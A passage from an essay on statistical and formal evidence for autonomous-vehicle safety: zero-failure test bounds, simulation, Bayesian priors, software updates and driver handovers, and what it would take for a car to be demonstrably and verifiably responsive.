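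A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the 3/*n* rule applies only to scenes drawn at random. Finding nothing is evidence in the car's favor only if the search would probably have found a failure had there been one. The tester could check this by planting faults in a copy of the software and counting how many the search finds, though this assumes that real faults are no harder to find than planted ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails because of a specific, non-obvious combination of events, not because some identifiable stress has grown too large. Following the near misses may therefore not lead to the failures.

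Simulation makes large numbers of tests practical. A million simulated crossings without a miss would bring the bound down to about three in a million, if the simulated streets included everything that affects the car. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheaper computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. This makes other doubts more important, such as whether to trust the test harness, which runs the software, and the oracle, which marks each result as right or wrong. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator shows people more clearly than a real camera would. More simulated runs won't reduce that 1%, but comparing simulated pictures with real ones might.

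Well-founded prior knowledge can replace some testing. Suppose two testers agree that a car either never fails in a certain kind of scene or fails one time in ten. After 30 flawless runs, a tester who began at even odds should be 96% sure that the car never fails, while one who began by giving this a 10% chance should be only 72% sure. After 100 flawless runs, both should be more than 99.9% sure. But if the alternative were a failure rate of one in a million, 100 flawless runs would barely change either tester's confidence.

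A manufacturer might base its prior on earlier products. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone who began in ignorance should assign a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to success on the next attempt. Eight successful cars would justify 90% confidence in the ninth if it is similar to the others. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They also found that combining a good record with a long failure-free test raises confidence, but not dramatically.

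Evidence about a system's internal workings can cover many scenarios at once. If a line of code cancels braking for people with bicycles, an engineer who reads it once knows what it does every time the software executes it. She may also prove that whenever the planner ranks braking first, the software sends a brake command within a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini warn that proofs can contain errors, and that they apply to a formal description of the product rather than the product itself. For example, a correct proof about the software wouldn't reveal a corroded connector.

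Such proofs look more promising for reactivity than for receptivity. Engineers can write short, explicit rules to connect the planner's ranking to the brakes, but a classifier learns its own mapping from pixels to the label "pedestrian", and nobody has a complete formal description of what people look like. Suryana and colleagues note that end-to-end models don't expose intermediate decisions that one could compare with human reasons, which is why their method relies on behaviour alone.

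Designers can make internal evidence easier to obtain. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if few components interact and their failures interact in simple ways. By that standard, a car with all its braking rules in one small module is easier to check than one whose rules are spread across a dozen places.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate parts gives their joint failure rate only if the parts fail independently. If they did, two recognition programs that each miss one person in 1,000 would both miss the same person only once in a million cases. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which combining separately written programs improved reliability much less than independence would predict, partly because an input that is difficult for one program is often difficult for another. To confirm a joint rate that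 low directly, a tester would need about three million flawless cases.

### Drivers who learn and software that changes

The zero-failure formula requires the system and its use to stay the same, and human-machine systems rarely do for long. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini pointing out this requirement in Kalra and Paddock's argument, which he otherwise defends.

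One staged failure may change how a driver responds to the next. If a tester stages 30 failures for the same man, she gets one surprise and 29 trials with someone who expects trouble. To observe 30 surprises, she needs 30 drivers, and even if they all respond well, the bound is still 9.5%. A bound of 1% would take about 300 drivers. For the result to apply to everyday use, each driver would also need weeks or months of uneventful driving beforehand.

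A software update can invalidate months of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic. If a fleet of that size received new software every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles. If nobody died and the developer ignored all earlier evidence, the upper bound on the death rate would be 18 per 100 million miles, more than 16 times the human benchmark.

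Rare takeovers provide even less evidence. If a car hands control to its driver once every 10,000 miles, and someone is in the road at one handover in 100, a fleet of these cars would have to drive a million miles for each relevant case. To show that drivers fail in fewer than 1% of these cases, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a failure. Staging the handovers would be quicker, but drivers may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

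Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability* lists, as one of the field's research needs, a shift from software reliability to measures of complete systems. For a car with a human driver, a complete measure has to include the handovers between car and driver, even though there are fewest cases of these.

### Demonstrably and verifiably responsive

A workable reading of "demonstrably and verifiably" in the tracking condition requires more than one documented reaction but less than proof for every possible scenario. The car that stops only for smoke in its cabin would qualify if one reaction were enough, and no car with a learned classifier and a human driver could qualify if complete proof were required.

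Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 paper offers a more useful reading, in which every claim about reliability comes with a level of confidence. They reject the common belief that they set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for.

On this reading, a system is demonstrably responsive when its makers can support a specific claim for each kind of reason. For example, they might claim that version 12 of a car braked in all 300 tests with wheelchair users on dry city streets in daylight, so its failure rate in such scenes is below 1% with 95% confidence. They would also have to say how they chose the scenes, why a dummy is a fair substitute for a person, and whether the driver knew about the tests. They would need a similar claim about how often the system acts on the reasons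 it has registered. When version 13 came out, they would have to show which results still applied.

For a system to be *verifiably* responsive, people outside the company must be able to check such claims. Waymo partly allows this by publishing the identifiers of its crash reports, so that other researchers can repeat its calculations. But the comparisons also depend on public records. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the insurance institute's complaint that America's patchwork of safety data makes crash rates hard to compare accurately. The institute's president, David Harkey, considers the present system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large-scale expansion, according to Infobae.

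Sometimes the evidence will fall short of the required level however carefully people collect it. Littlewood and Strigini say the remaining choices are to deploy the system with limited confidence, not deploy it, or set a lower requirement, at least for the start of its working life. They regard setting a lower requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that can adapt as the technology develops. For example, a regulator could first admit a car to a few quiet streets and specify in advance what evidence the operator must produce before the car may drive past a hospital.
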